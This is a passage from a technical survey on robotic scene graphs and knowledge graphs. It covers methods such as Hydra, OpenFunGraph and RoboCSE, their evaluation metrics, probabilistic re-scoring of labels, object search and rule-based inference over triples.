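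ConceptGraphs can label anything a VLM can describe, but it writes the captions and links only after the robot has finished recording. *Foundations of Spatial Perception for Robotics* (Hughes, Chang and colleagues, 2023) presents Hydra, which works while the robot explores, and tests it on a wheeled robot and a four-legged one. Hydra turns images and motion-sensor readings into a layered graph in real time. The lowest layer is a 3D surface with object labels. Above it are the objects, then a network of "places" that describes the free space a robot can move through. Hydra groups places into rooms by the shape of the free space, and a neural network infers each room's type from its objects, such as a kitchen from a stove and a fridge. When the robot recognises a spot it has visited before, Hydra corrects the accumulated position error in all the layers together.

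Hughes and colleagues argue that large maps need layers because of memory. Suppose a map divides a volume $V$ into cells with edge length $\delta$ and stores $L$ possible labels for every cell. Its memory grows as

$$L \cdot \frac{V}{\delta^3}.$$

With 40 labels, a map of one office floor already takes about 450 mebibytes. In a layered graph, all the cells of a chair point to one chair node, which holds the label once. Memory then grows as

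$$\frac{V}{\delta^3} + N_{\text{objects}} + N_{\text{rooms}} + \dots + N_{\text{buildings}},$$

where each $N$ counts the nodes on one layer. The number of labels no longer multiplies the number of cells. Hydra also replaces most of the cells with a surface and the network of places, which shrinks the remaining large term.

Hydra gains speed by limiting its vocabulary to object and room types that Hughes and colleagues choose in advance, according to the robot's tasks. They suggest listing the objects and relations mentioned in the instructions the robot is expected to receive. A list made for navigation may include "chair" and "table" but no label for a steel bottle, which then cannot appear in the graph as a bottle.

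### Connecting the scene graph to an ontology

Neither method adds general knowledge about bottles beyond what a language model writes in a caption. Rotondi and colleagues note that software cannot practically extract every attribute of an object while building the graph, because nobody knows yet which attributes a later task will need. If the object's node links to a type in an ontology, the robot can look up the rest when needed.

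Nguyen, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Actionable Robot Knowledge Bases by Combining 3D Scene Graphs*, turn simulated homes into knowledge graphs. They first convert each home into Universal Scene Description, a file format from Pixar that stores each object's shape, joints and physical properties. A program compares the objects' names and shapes with the classes in an ontology and proposes likely matches. After people confirm the labels in a web-based tool, the software converts the labelled scene into a knowledge graph. KnowRob, a knowledge system for household robots, loads the graph and answers queries about it. The classes come from SOMA, an ontology of everyday activities, and its extensions for household objects, which list typical parts, materials and uses. Experts wrote part of this material and took the rest from public collections such as ConceptNet.

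Nguyen and colleagues assume that the robot has all the data about its surroundings and that every object has a unique name. Their method therefore starts from perfect segmentation, data association and recognition. With a graph built from real sensor data, the hard part would be matching labels to ontology classes. Hydra uses a fixed list of labels, which someone can match by hand once. But ConceptGraphs generates a new caption for each object, such as "a silver insulated flask", and a program has to decide whether that means a bottle, a vase or a thermos.

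The conversion also fills in missing physical properties. If a scene file lacks an object's mass, the software computes one from the shape, assuming uniform density. A bottle is hollow and may be half full, so the computed mass could be far from the real one.

### Measuring the quality of the graph

For ConceptGraphs, Gu and colleagues paid crowd workers to judge graphs of seven rooms and offices from a collection of 3D indoor scans. A caption counted as correct if at least two of its three raters accepted it. On average, 71% of the captions and 88% of the links were correct. Each graph had between 23 and 60 valid objects and at most five duplicates. Gu and colleagues attribute most of the wrong captions to LLaVA, an early VLM, so newer models should do better.

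A triple is correct only if both its nodes and the link between them are correct. If the errors were independent, about 44% of the triples would be correct (0.71 × 0.71 × 0.88). The ratings measure precision, the share of the graph's contents that is correct, so they don't show how many objects and relations the graph missed.

Recall is the share of true facts that the graph contains, and measuring it requires a reference graph that people have made of the same room. The most direct way to compare the two whole graphs is to count the fewest additions, deletions and relabellings that turn one into the other. A program then has to work out which node in one graph corresponds to which node in the other, and two graphs with 20 nodes each allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to pair their nodes. Rotondi and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every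 case quickly as graphs grow.

Researchers therefore usually check one triple at a time. Zhang, Delitzas and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Vocabulary Functional 3D Scene Graphs for Real-World Indoor Spaces*, adapted a measure called recall@k for this. Suppose the reference contains (handle, opens, cabinet) and the method has written "metal pull" for the handle. The program ranks all the labels in the dataset by their similarity to "metal pull". If "handle" is among the top $k$, and the predicted object overlaps the real handle in space at all, the node counts as found. A triple counts only if both nodes and the relation pass, and

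$$\text{recall@}k = \frac{\text{reference triples found}}{\text{all reference triples}}.$$

The measure misses some errors. False extra triples do not lower the score. Any overlap counts as a match, so one badly drawn box around a row of drawers could count as several drawers. Each triple is also scored separately, so a graph that represents one cabinet as two, each with one of the real cabinet's two handles, would get a perfect score.

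### Handles, knobs and switches

Zhang and colleagues used this measure to test a new kind of graph, the functional scene graph. Ordinary scene graphs relate whole objects by position, but a robot that has to open a cabinet needs to find the handle. Functional scene graphs add nodes for the parts that people operate and links for what those parts do. These links can be local, as between a door and its handle, or remote, as between a television and its remote control.

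OpenFunGraph, a method from Zhang and colleagues, uses a language model's general knowledge to find small parts of objects. When it detects a door, GPT-4 lists the parts that a door may have, and the detector searches the image for "door. handle" instead of just "handle". A language model then links parts to the objects they touch, and then looks for links between the remaining parts and objects they don't touch. When Zhang and colleagues asked the model for all the links at once, recall@5 fell from 60.4% to 34.8% on one dataset and from 29.8% to 20.2% on the other.

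The lower figures come from FunGraph3D, a set of kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms from 14 real homes. On this dataset, OpenFunGraph found both correct nodes for 45.8% of the triples and named the relation correctly for 65.1% of those, which gives the 29.8%. More triples failed because of the nodes than because of the relation. At $k = 3$, a version of ConceptGraphs that Zhang and colleagues adapted to functional relations found 58.0% of the objects but only 2.5% of the handles, knobs and switches.

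Three methods from 2026 improved on these results. *FunFact* (Fu, Zurbrügg and colleagues, 2026) searches for parts inside an enlarged crop of each object and then estimates all the links together. *Hierarchical and Holistic Open-Vocabulary Functional 3D Scene Graphs for Indoor Spaces* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds tabletop objects such as bottles with caps to the reference graphs, and intermediate parts such as the drawer between a cabinet and a knob. Without the drawers, a robot that has to open the second drawer finds several knobs linked to the same cabinet and can't tell them apart. *Functional-SLAM* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds the graph while the camera is still moving and estimates the camera's pose at the same time. The last two papers also test FunGraph, an older method that uses a detector trained on functional parts.

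| Recall@5 for triples on FunGraph3D | OpenFunGraph | FunGraph | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 29.8% | not tested | 48.7% |
| Hu and colleagues, with bottles and drawers | 21.8% | 19.1% | 55.6% |
| Hu and colleagues, reference camera poses | 17.8% | 40.4% | not tested |
| Hu and colleagues, estimated camera poses | 11.6% | 27.1% | 41.1% |

Scores can't be compared across rows. The test with bottles and drawers uses more reference triples and different matching rules, and OpenFunGraph with extra instructions reached 35.1% in it. The Functional-SLAM tests use shorter video segments and another language model. FunGraph scores more than twice as high as OpenFunGraph in one evaluation and slightly lower in another. The new method leads within each row, but a method's score depends heavily on what the annotators chose to include.

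Scores can also depend on how the reference labels are worded. On SceneFun3D, the second dataset, Fu and colleagues' method found 41.0% of the triples and OpenFunGraph found 60.4%. Fu and colleagues attribute the gap to generic reference labels, which penalise a specific answer such as "television stand" where the reference has "cabinet". They found several such cases by hand but did not measure how much of the gap these explain.

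To measure precision, Fu and colleagues built FunThor, a set of 12 simulated rooms in which the simulator supplies every functional relation. Their method found 49.3% of the relations, while OpenFunGraph found 12.2%. But only 31.9% of the triples their method produced were correct, so a robot relying on this graph would act on a false triple about two times in three.

### How early errors spread

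Most of these tests give the method accurate camera poses computed after the recording, but a robot has to estimate its pose as it moves. In the Functional-SLAM experiments on SceneFun3D, the estimated camera path was off by 33 millimetres on average, about the width of a cabinet knob. When Hu and colleagues gave OpenFunGraph these estimates instead of the reference poses, its recall@5 for triples fell from 14.5% to 3.5%. Recall@3 fell from 43.5% to 29.4% for objects and from 52.9% to 15.0% for small parts (handles, knobs and switches).

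Functional-SLAM limits the damage from camera pose errors by storing each object's shape relative to one chosen camera view. When the software later corrects the pose of that view, the object moves with it. A variant that stored shapes in fixed room coordinates and matched objects the way OpenFunGraph does had a recall@5 of 25.7% on FunGraph3D, compared with 41.1% for the full method. Even so, the full method reached only 9.7% on SceneFun3D, less than the older methods with reference poses. It takes 2.6 seconds to process an image, which is much faster than the older methods' 17 to 50 seconds but too slow to use every image from a moving camera.

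Data association can fail even when the poses are right. Neighbouring drawers look the same and their boxes overlap, so views of two drawers can merge into one node. Hu and colleagues' hierarchical method compares colour, label, position in the image and position in the room before merging two views. Replacing it with OpenFunGraph's simpler matching lowered recall from 55.6% to 40.9%. Colour helps distinguish different spice bottles in a row, but it can't separate identical ones.

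The link between a handle and its drawer is also uncertain in any one image. From some angles, a handle appears to belong to the cabinet door next to it. The hierarchical method therefore accumulates evidence over many images. If a VLM gives a link the score $s_\tau$ in image $\tau$, the total evidence is

$$L = \sum_\tau \log \frac{s_\tau}{1 - s_\tau}.$$

Three images with a score of 0.7 give total log-odds of 2.54, or a probability of 93%. A fourth image with a score of 0.2 lowers it to 76%. The sum treats the images as independent, but successive video frames are not. If a VLM misreads a shadow the same way in ten frames and gives a false link a score of 0.6 each time, the link's probability reaches 98%. The method has two further terms that keep it from settling too early or switching back and forth, but they don't correct for repeated errors.

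Some errors arise because it is unclear what counts as one object. Fu and colleagues report that their method sometimes fuses a wall of cabinets into one object. It also splits a microwave's control panel into separate buttons where the reference graph has a single panel. Built-in furniture and piles of clutter have no obvious boundaries. One node for the wall of cabinets may be enough for navigation, but a robot that has to put a cup away needs a node for each door.

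A model that writes the whole graph in one step would avoid passing errors from one program to the next. In an example from *MomaGraph* (2025), a VLM receives several images and the instruction to turn off the light. It writes a graph with two nodes, "light switch" and "light", joined by a link labelled "control". It adds that the switch is far from the light and to its right. The output has no coordinates, so the robot still has to locate the switch. The graph has only one switch and one light, so the example doesn't test whether the model can choose the right switch from several.

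### Which switch controls which lamp

Links are harder to infer in a room with three switches and four lamps, because a photograph may not show which switch controls which lamp. Zhang and colleagues could not visit the rooms in SceneFun3D, so they annotated only links that a viewer can recognise from the images. For FunGraph3D, they had the owners wear a headset camera while using the switches and appliances, and took the correct links from the video. This difference in annotation may be one reason the scores on FunGraph3D are lower, although its rooms are also more crowded.

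OpenFunGraph asks a VLM and a language model for clues, such as whether a switch is on the wall below a lamp, and gives each remote link a confidence score. Choosing the linked object at random instead reduced recall@5 only from 29.8% to 26.8%. The gain from the clues is modest, but this doesn't show that they are useless, because remote links are a minority of the links in the data.

Fu and colleagues use the fact that many controls come in matching sets. On a stove, each knob normally controls one burner. Their method considers every possible link between knobs and burners and favours short ones. It then multiplies the probability of each arrangement by a factor for every knob and burner:

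$$\phi = \begin{cases} b^{\,n-1} & \text{if } n \ge 1, \\ b^2 & \text{if } n = 0, \end{cases}$$

where $n$ is the number of links at that knob or burner and $b$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $b = 0.1$, a knob with one burner keeps its full weight, a knob with two burners gets 0.1 and a knob with none gets 0.01. Suppose a robot turns the left knob and sees the left burner heat up. A link from the right knob to the left burner would now give that burner two links, so the probability shifts to the right burner. One test has helped settle both knobs.

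The joint estimate made the confidence scores for light switches and stove knobs much more reliable. Fu and colleagues measured the average gap between a method's stated confidence and the share of links that are correct at that confidence. For these switches and knobs, the gap was 0.07 with their method, 0.45 without the joint estimate, and 0.51 with OpenFunGraph. Across all types of link, their method's gap was still 0.36. A robot can use good confidence scores to choose which links to test, but if a switch is equally likely to control either of two lamps, the robot still has to press it to find out.

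In *SpotLight* (Engelbracht, Zurbrügg and colleagues, 2024), a robot photographs each lamp, presses a switch and photographs the lamps again. A VLM compares the two pictures of each lamp and reports whether it went on, went off or stayed the same. It uses two pictures because it struggled to judge from one whether a lamp was on. If a lamp changed, the software adds a link from the switch to that lamp. A switch that operates two lamps gets two links, and two switches that operate the same lamp each get a link to it.

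The robot first has to operate the switch, which is hard. Engelbracht and colleagues mounted nine common Swiss switches on a shelf and had the robot try each one ten times. It succeeded in 84% of attempts from 1.5 metres straight ahead and in 68% from 2 metres at varying angles. Success from the nearer position was 52% when the robot used one close-up view of the switch instead of four. They showed that the robot could learn links but did not report how often the links were correct. A failed press would usually leave a link missing, since no lamp changes. A false link requires a coincidence, such as a person turning on a lamp at the same moment.

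*ArtiSG* (2025) builds functional graphs from human demonstrations with doors, drawers and similar objects. In real scenes, two methods that rely on appearance found only 45.7% and 51.9% of the functional elements because they missed what the paper calls implicit elements, presumably ones without a visible handle or button. A person can reveal such an element by pushing on a plain cabinet front to open it.

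A robot can also find objects that no camera has seen by acting on the scene. Rotondi and colleagues describe a tabletop robot that chooses which drawers and doors to open to learn the most about the scene, then stores in the graph the actions that lead to each object. For example, the graph may link a fork inside a cabinet to the action of opening the door, which depends on first moving a condiment bottle out of the way.

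## Filling gaps and correcting recognition with stored regularities

A scene graph built from sensor data contains wrong labels and lacks many true links. General knowledge about what usually goes with what can correct some of these errors. For example, a small red cylinder below a fire extinguisher sign is probably a fire extinguisher, even if it looks like a bottle. A robot can use such regularities to re-score an uncertain label, guess a missing relation, or decide where to look for an object it has not yet seen. These conclusions are only probable, unlike deductions from declared rules, and they are wrong in exceptional cases.

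### Re-scoring an uncertain label

Let $x$ be the image of an object, $s$ its surroundings and $c$ a possible type. Bayes' rule combines the two sources of evidence as

$$P(c \mid x, s) = \frac{P(x \mid c)\,P(c \mid s)}{\sum_{c'} P(x \mid c')\,P(c' \mid s)}.$$

$P(x \mid c)$ measures how well the image fits the type, and $P(c \mid s)$ is how common the type is in such surroundings. The formula assumes that the surroundings have no effect on an object's appearance once its type is known. If the detector was trained on equal numbers of images of each type, its scores can stand in for $P(x \mid c)$.

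Suppose a detector gives an object on the floor below a fire extinguisher sign a score of 0.6 for "bottle" and 0.4 for "fire extinguisher". If 90% of the objects in such places are extinguishers and 10% are bottles, multiplying each score by the matching frequency gives 0.06 for the bottle and 0.36 for the extinguisher. The probability of an extinguisher is therefore 86%, so the context changes the most likely label from "bottle" to "fire extinguisher".

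Now someone leaves a real bottle in the same place. The detector has a better view and gives "bottle" 0.8 and "fire extinguisher" 0.2. Multiplying these by the context probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 gives 0.08 and 0.18, so the software relabels the bottle as an extinguisher with 69% confidence. The detector would need to score "bottle" above 0.9 to overrule the context. If the 90% is accurate, the rule still reduces total errors, but the remaining errors fall mostly on objects in unusual places. This is a serious drawback for a safety robot, which should report a bottle standing where an extinguisher belongs.

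The fire extinguisher example comes from research on HanS, a robot that patrols the Knowledge Media Institute at the Open University in Britain to look for hazards such as a paper cup on a portable heater. An earlier analysis of its recognition errors suggested that knowledge of objects' relative sizes could have helped in 74% of cases. Chiatti, Motta and colleagues (2020) tested this idea in *Fit to Measure* on 60 types of object from the institute.

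They sorted the types by hand according to front area (five classes from extra-small to extra-large), depth (flat, thin, thick or bulky) and proportions (taller than wide, wider than tall, or about equal). A type can belong to several classes, since cardboard boxes come in all sizes. A neural network trained on ten photographs of each type then ranked the possible labels for an object. The software estimated the object's size from a depth image and removed any label that did not fit. This is cruder than Bayes' rule, because each label either keeps its score or is removed.

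The test set had 1,414 objects that HanS photographed on a patrol, with outlines drawn by hand. Chiatti and colleagues compared three ways of deciding which labels to check. The table shows the share of objects that ended up with the right label.

| Labels checked against size | Area only | Area, depth and proportions |
|---|---|---|
| None (neural network alone) | 48% | 48% |
| Only the wrong ones | 60% | 62% |
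| All | 49% | 39% |
| Only those the network was unsure of | 55% | 51% |

The second row is an upper limit, because a robot does not know which of its labels are wrong. Checking every label against all three properties lowered accuracy by nine points, because it also rejected correct labels. Each extra property is another chance to reject the correct type. If the software measured each property correctly 85% of the time, and the errors were independent, the correct type would pass all three checks only 61% of the time. Size measurements can be wrong, for example, when furniture hides part of an object or when glass or shiny metal distorts the depth reading.

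The fourth row shows the practical result. The software left a label alone if the image closely matched a reference photograph and the same type appeared at least three times among the five best matches. When it used area alone, it corrected about 100 more wrong labels than it introduced. Chiatti and colleagues chose the thresholds by repeated trials, so the gain may be somewhat smaller elsewhere.

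Chiatti, Motta and Daga (2022), in *Robots with Commonsense*, then automated much of the method and added spatial knowledge. They took object dimensions from ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models, and from Amazon, but still had to collect measurements by hand for 14 of the 60 types. For spatial relations they used Visual Genome, a set of about 108,000 photographs in which people had annotated relations such as "coat stand on floor". They measured how typical a relation $r$ between types $a$ and $b$ is by

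$$\text{typicality}(a, r, b) = \frac{N(a,r,b)}{N(a,r,\cdot) + N(\cdot,r,b) - N(a,r,b)},$$

where $N$ counts annotations and a dot stands for any type. In their example, a coat stand is on something 200 times, something is on the floor 500 times, and both are true 100 times. The typicality is 100/600, or about 0.17.

Typicality differs from the $P(c \mid s)$ of Bayes' rule, and it can mislead. If the collection gained 5,000 annotations of other things on floors, the typicality of a coat stand on the floor would fall to about 0.02, although coat stands would be on floors as often as before. The software subtracts the typicality from 1 and adds the result to the distance between the object's image and the reference image, so the influence of context depends on the scale of those distances. The software skips objects that the network labels as people, because people appear next to many kinds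 of objects.

Spatial knowledge also depends on the labels of the neighbouring objects. If the network mistakes the fire extinguisher sign for a monitor, the sign no longer helps and may make recognition worse. Chiatti and colleagues therefore ran the test once with the true labels of all neighbours and once with the labels the network had predicted.

| Method | True neighbour labels | Predicted neighbour labels |
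|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 48% | 48% |
| With size | 51% | 51% |
| With spatial relations | 49% | 48% |
| With both, one after the other | 53% | 52% |
| With both, by vote | 55% | 54% |

Spatial relations alone added one point at best, and nothing when the neighbours' labels came from the network. They helped more in combination with size. The voting method takes the original ranking and the ranking filtered by size, removes labels with no typical relation to the neighbours from both, and picks the label that appears most often. But the 54% is no better than the 55% that Chiatti and colleagues reached in 2020 with area alone and hand-picked thresholds. The 2022 experiment did not test area alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain needed spatial knowledge.

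The starting point of 48% also matters, because a network trained on ten photographs of each type makes many mistakes that a size check can catch. A stronger recogniser makes fewer of these mistakes, but the check still wrongly rejects about the same share of its labels, so the software should let context overrule it less often.

### Guessing a missing relation

Suppose a graph contains the facts that a thermos can be filled, is found in kitchens and is made of steel, but nothing about whether a robot can pick it up. Link prediction estimates which missing triples are likely to be true from the triples already stored. One common method, called embedding, gives every entity a vector (a list of numbers) and every relation a mapping, such as a matrix. The score of a triple with head $h$, relation $r$ and tail $t$ is then

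$$f(h, r, t) = v_h^\top W_r\, v_t,$$

where $v_h$ and $v_t$ are the vectors and $W_r$ is the matrix. A higher score means that the triple is more plausible.

As a small example, let each vector have two numbers and let the matrix for "can be" leave vectors unchanged. If "filled" is (1, 0) and "picked up" is (0, 1), an object's first number is its score for "filled" and its second is its score for "picked up". The mug, at (0.9, 0.8), scores high for both, while the cabinet, at (0.9, −0.7), scores high only for "filled". The thermos shares many facts with the mug, so training gives it a similar vector, perhaps (0.8, 0.6). Its score for "picked up" is then 0.6, although no stored triple mentions it. A kitchen sink can also be filled and is also made of steel, so it may wrongly get a high score for "picked up" unless other facts separate it from the thermos.

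Training starts from random numbers and adjusts them to raise the scores of true triples and lower those of false ones. The loss for one triple is $-\log \sigma(y \cdot f(h, r, t))$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $y$ is 1 for a true triple and −1 for a false one. Graphs rarely list false facts, so the software creates them by replacing part of a true triple and assuming that any triple not in the graph is false. Some of these created triples are true, so training lowers the scores of facts the method should find.

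Daruna, Liu and colleagues (2019) introduced this approach to robotics with *RoboCSE*. They took over 15,000 triples, many of them repeats, from 120 rooms in AI2-THOR, a household simulator. The triples linked 83 items to their locations, to 17 materials and to 17 possible uses. When they withheld some of the distinct triples from training, RoboCSE ranked the missing answers better than a method based on Word2Vec, which represents words by the contexts in which they appear. It also beat the estimated limit for a purely logical system, which could determine that the answer was a use but would have to guess which of the 17.

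In a second test, the robot had to predict facts about rooms it had not seen. Daruna and colleagues compared RoboCSE with a simple frequency count, which returns the most common answer in the training rooms. With 24 training rooms of each type, the two methods scored within one percentage point of each other. Both scored above 90% when naming a relation or the tail of a triple, such as the location of a mug, but only a little above 40% when naming the head, as in "what can be filled?", a question robots often need to answer when planning. RoboCSE did better than the frequency count with up to about nine training rooms, and also when Daruna and colleagues trained both methods in the simulator and tested them on object locations in Matterport3D, a collection of scans of real buildings.

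RoboCSE needed 96 kilobytes for 352 distinct triples, while a Bayesian logic network, which stores a probability for every combination of related facts, needed about 100 terabytes for the same triples. However, RoboCSE's scores only rank the answers and are not true probabilities, so they cannot be used directly in Bayes' rule. RoboCSE also gives the same answer in every home, because it considers only the two known parts of the triple, and it cannot learn new facts without retraining.

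Embeddings did less well in a test on human actions. In *Knowledge Graph Completion for Action Prediction on Situational Graphs*, Arustashvili, Deigmöller and Paulheim (2025) built a graph of 13,928 nodes and 32,577 links from 540 recordings, in which six people each performed nine tasks, such as preparing cereal or sawing, ten times. The links connect each task to its steps, each step to the objects involved, and each step to the next. The methods had to predict the overall task or the next step, which a robot would need to know to help.

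Arustashvili and colleagues compared seven embedding methods with two frequency counts and with GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024 that received the triples as text and some solved examples. The first count used only the actions, while the second used each action with its object, so "hold whisk" counted separately from "hold hammer".

| Share of first guesses that were right | Overall task | Next step |
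|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 11% | 7% |
| Frequency of actions | 11% | 69.1% |
| Frequency of actions with objects | 76% | 81.7% |
| Best embedding method (RotatE) | 3.9% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 13.0% |

The embeddings did worse than random guessing at naming the task. The comparison may be unfair, because the random guess chooses among nine tasks, whereas the embedding methods may have ranked every node in the graph. But that would not explain the gap in predicting the next step. Arustashvili and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the graph being split into 540 separate pieces, one for each recording. Embeddings learn from shared connections, and this graph has few.

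The frequency counts also had an advantage, because the test set was two of each person's ten repetitions of each task and the counts already included the other eight. They might do worse with a new person in another kitchen. GPT-4o-mini could recognise cooking from a list of steps and objects but could not predict which small movement came next. A newer language model would probably do better, although the order in which one person reaches for things is not general knowledge. In both studies, a frequency count equalled or beat the embeddings whenever data were plentiful, so it is a sensible method to try first and a necessary baseline.

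Link prediction works best for type-level facts. It can establish that mugs are often ceramic, but it cannot determine what a particular mug is made of, for the same reason that a lookup by type cannot.

### Choosing where to search for an unseen object

If someone asks for a mug and the scene graph contains none, the software can add a node for the missing mug and mark it as unobserved. The node has links to several candidate places instead of a position, and it has no points in the 3D map. Each link has a probability based on where mugs usually are. The probabilities might be 0.5 for the cabinet, 0.2 for the counter, 0.2 for the desk, and 0.1 for somewhere else.

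The robot should also consider how long each place takes to check. Suppose the counter takes 5 seconds, the desk 30, and the cabinet 40 because the robot has to open it. If the robot always notices the mug when it looks in the right place, and the times do not depend on the order, it should start with the place that has the highest probability divided by time. The counter comes first with 0.04 per second, then the cabinet with 0.0125 and the desk with 0.007. This order takes 46 seconds on average, compared with 51.5 if the robot checks the cabinet before the counter. In a real home the walking distance depends on where the robot already is, so this order is only a good approximation.

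Each failed search changes the probabilities. If the robot searches place $j$, which has probability $p_j$, and would notice the mug there with probability $d$, then after finding nothing

$$p_j' = \frac{p_j(1-d)}{1 - p_j d}, \qquad p_i' = \frac{p_i}{1 - p_j d} \quad \text{for every other place } i.$$

With $d = 0.7$ for a cluttered cabinet, a search that finds nothing lowers the cabinet's probability from 0.5 to 0.23, so the robot may have to look there again. When the robot finds a mug, the software gives the node a position and removes the other links. Until then, other programs must treat the node as a guess, or a planner may send the robot to grasp a mug that is not there. The method is slowest when the mug is somewhere unusual, such as the bathroom, because the robot looks there last.

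The closest experiment is a navigation test in *Scene-Driven Multimodal Knowledge Graph Construction for Embodied AI* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2023). It uses REVERIE, a benchmark in which a simulated agent has to find an object in a building from an instruction such as "Go to the dining room and clear everything from the dining table". At each step, the agent looks up facts about the objects in view, and a neural network combines these facts with the instruction and the agent's history to choose the next move. The facts include typical locations, but the network determines how they are used, and there is no explicit list of places to search.

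Song and colleagues compared facts from ConceptNet, a large general graph of everyday knowledge, with facts from ManipMob-MMKG, a smaller graph, with pictures, that they built for indoor robots. The table gives the results for 3,753 instructions in buildings that the agent had not seen in training. The last column scores a success lower the longer the agent's route was relative to the shortest one.

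| Source of facts | Success | Average path | Success weighted by path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a different navigation method) | 14.4% | 45.3 m | 7.2% |
| ConceptNet | 19.1% | 26.3 m | 11.8% |
| ManipMob-MMKG | 20.0% | 20.4 m | 16.1% |

The first row doesn't isolate the value of knowledge, because its navigation method also differs. The other two rows differ only in the graph. With the smaller graph, the agent succeeded on about 34 more instructions, a small gain, but its average path was more than a fifth shorter. It passed a place from which it could have succeeded in 27.7% of runs, compared with 31.4% with ConceptNet. So the smaller graph helped the agent wander less and stop in the right place more often, rather than reach more targets. The test is easier than searching a home for a mug, because an instruction such as the one above already names the room.

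### Curated graphs and language models as sources

Each of these uses needs regularities, which can come from people, counts over large collections, or a language model. Song and colleagues cite estimates of over $2 per statement for early hand-made graphs and about $0.15 for projects that extract facts from web pages. At those rates, the 178,620 links in ManipMob-MMKG would cost roughly $357,000 or $27,000, but five volunteers built the graph in about four days.

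Scene-MMKG was quick to build because it used a language model to decide what the graph should cover and took most of the facts from elsewhere. The model received descriptions of a scene, such as a kitchen, and listed the concepts that matter there. Software added broader and narrower terms from existing vocabularies and merged concepts with similar meanings. It then filled in facts from ConceptNet and two other general graphs, and added text and images collected for the specific scene. When a general fact conflicted with a scene-specific one, the scene-specific fact was kept. This method limits the harm from invented facts, because an irrelevant concept listed by the language model wastes some space but doesn't add a false statement to the graph.

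Large general graphs have little detail about households. ConceptNet has about 21 million links, but Song and colleagues found existing graphs sparse in the details that robots need and uneven across categories. Chiatti and colleagues had the same problem finding the sizes of ordinary office objects. Adding more facts doesn't always help. ManipMob-MMKG had 1,580 attributes, many of them rare or overlapping, so Song and colleagues split compound attributes such as "frame length" into a part and a property, and merged near-synonyms such as "measure" and "size". Without this clean-up, the agent succeeded on 17.6% of the instructions in new buildings, fewer than with ConceptNet.

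A language model covers far more household situations than any of these graphs, and it can answer questions that nobody anticipated. For RecipeMasterLLM, Bozcuoğlu and Liu fine-tuned CodeLlama, an open model with 13 billion parameters, to write the graph's facts itself. They trained it on 350 task descriptions in the format of the RoboEarth graph. Some came from RoboEarth and GPT-4 generated the others, and people reviewed each one before training. When a user gives an order, the model looks up information about the apartment, writes the necessary triples and adds them to the graph. The robot's control program then reads its instructions from the graph.

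People reviewed the training examples, but no one reviews new triples before the control program acts on them. The program checks whether the robot has the abilities each action needs, and stops if it doesn't, but it does not check whether the triples are true. The instructions require the model to use class names from the ontology, which helps prevent it from making up names, but it can still give an object the wrong class, as it did when it classified the table in the drink example as a bed. "Bed-PieceOfFurniture" is a valid class, so a vocabulary check would miss the error. A rule that nothing can be both a table and a bed would catch it only if the graph already listed the object as a table.

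Mistakes are easier to correct in a graph than in a language model. Once someone notices that table_1 has the wrong type, changing one triple fixes it for every program that queries the graph. A language model has no single entry to change. Its users can add the right fact to its instructions or retrain it, but it may still make the same mistake in another apartment. This is a reason to use the language model to propose facts and to store in the graph only those that pass a check, such as a comparison with counts from real homes or an observation by the robot.

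The robot's own guesses can also corrupt the stored counts. Suppose the robot has recorded 90 extinguishers and 10 bottles below extinguisher signs, then sees ten more bottles there and, because of the context, labels each one an extinguisher. If the software counts these corrected labels, the recorded share of extinguishers rises to 91%, while the true share falls to 82%. The next bottle is then even more likely to be mislabeled. To avoid this, the software has to keep the detector's original scores and update the counts only from objects identified without context.

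## Logical inference over triples and the limits of what triples can say

Software can derive new facts by applying declared rules to triples, which is called logical inference. For example, if the robot is holding the bottle and the robot is in the kitchen, then the bottle is in the kitchen. This conclusion is certain if the stored facts are true, whereas the fact that mugs are usually in the cabinet only gives the robot a reason to look there first.

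### Deriving a fact step by step

Suppose the robot has taken bottle_3 out of the cabinet and holds it in its right hand. The graph contains these triples, among others:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| bottle_3 | is_a | Bottle |
| Bottle | can_hold | liquid |
| robot_1 | has_hand | right_hand |
| right_hand | holds | bottle_3 |
| robot_1 | located_in | kitchen_1 |

The ontology declares three rules, in which each letter stands for any node:

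$$\begin{aligned}
&(x, \text{is\_a}, T),\ (T, \text{can\_hold}, y) \;\Rightarrow\; (x, \text{can\_hold}, y)\\
&(r, \text{has\_hand}, h),\ (h, \text{holds}, x) \;\Rightarrow\; (r, \text{carries}, x)\\
&(r, \text{carries}, x),\ (r, \text{located\_in}, p) \;\Rightarrow\; (x, \text{located\_in}, p)
\end{aligned}$$

The first rule, inheritance, passes a property from a type to its members. The second, a property chain, replaces two links in a row, from the robot to its hand and from the hand to the object, with one direct link. The third gives a carried object the location of whoever carries it.

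In forward chaining, the software compares the rules with the stored triples and adds every conclusion whose conditions hold. The first pass adds (bottle_3, can_hold, liquid) and (robot_1, carries, bottle_3). The second pass uses the new "carries" triple to add (bottle_3, located_in, kitchen_1). A third pass adds nothing new, so the process stops.

A query is a pattern with a blank in it. To find something in the kitchen that can hold water, a program searches for every $x$ that satisfies both (x, located_in, kitchen_1) and (x, can_hold, liquid). The results include bottle_3, although nobody entered either triple for it.

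Software can also work backwards from a question, as the programming language Prolog does. Paulius and Sun give an example in which a room is a kitchen if it contains a fridge and a stove. To find out whether room_4 is a kitchen, Prolog looks for a fridge in room_4 and then for a stove. Another of their rules makes any room with a sofa a living room, so a kitchen with a sofa would count as both a kitchen and a living room.

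### A graph in three layers

*ONTOPLAN* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies such rules to whole buildings, as the basis for a system that plans household tasks. Its graph has three layers. The ontology layer defines the types and the meaning of each relation, including the rules. The static layer holds what rarely changes, such as the rooms, the floors and the doors that connect them. The dynamic layer holds the objects, their states and their positions. A new house requires new facts in the static and dynamic layers but can use the same ontology.

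Other programs query the graph with "ask" and insert or delete triples in its dynamic layer with "tell". When the robot takes a toothbrush out of a storage cabinet, "tell" inserts (right_hand, holds, toothbrush_213) and deletes the triple that placed the toothbrush inside the cabinet. The database then derives that the robot carries the toothbrush and drops the derived fact that the cabinet contains it. When the robot walks into the exercise room, "tell" changes only the robot's location. The rules then derive the toothbrush's new room, floor and building.

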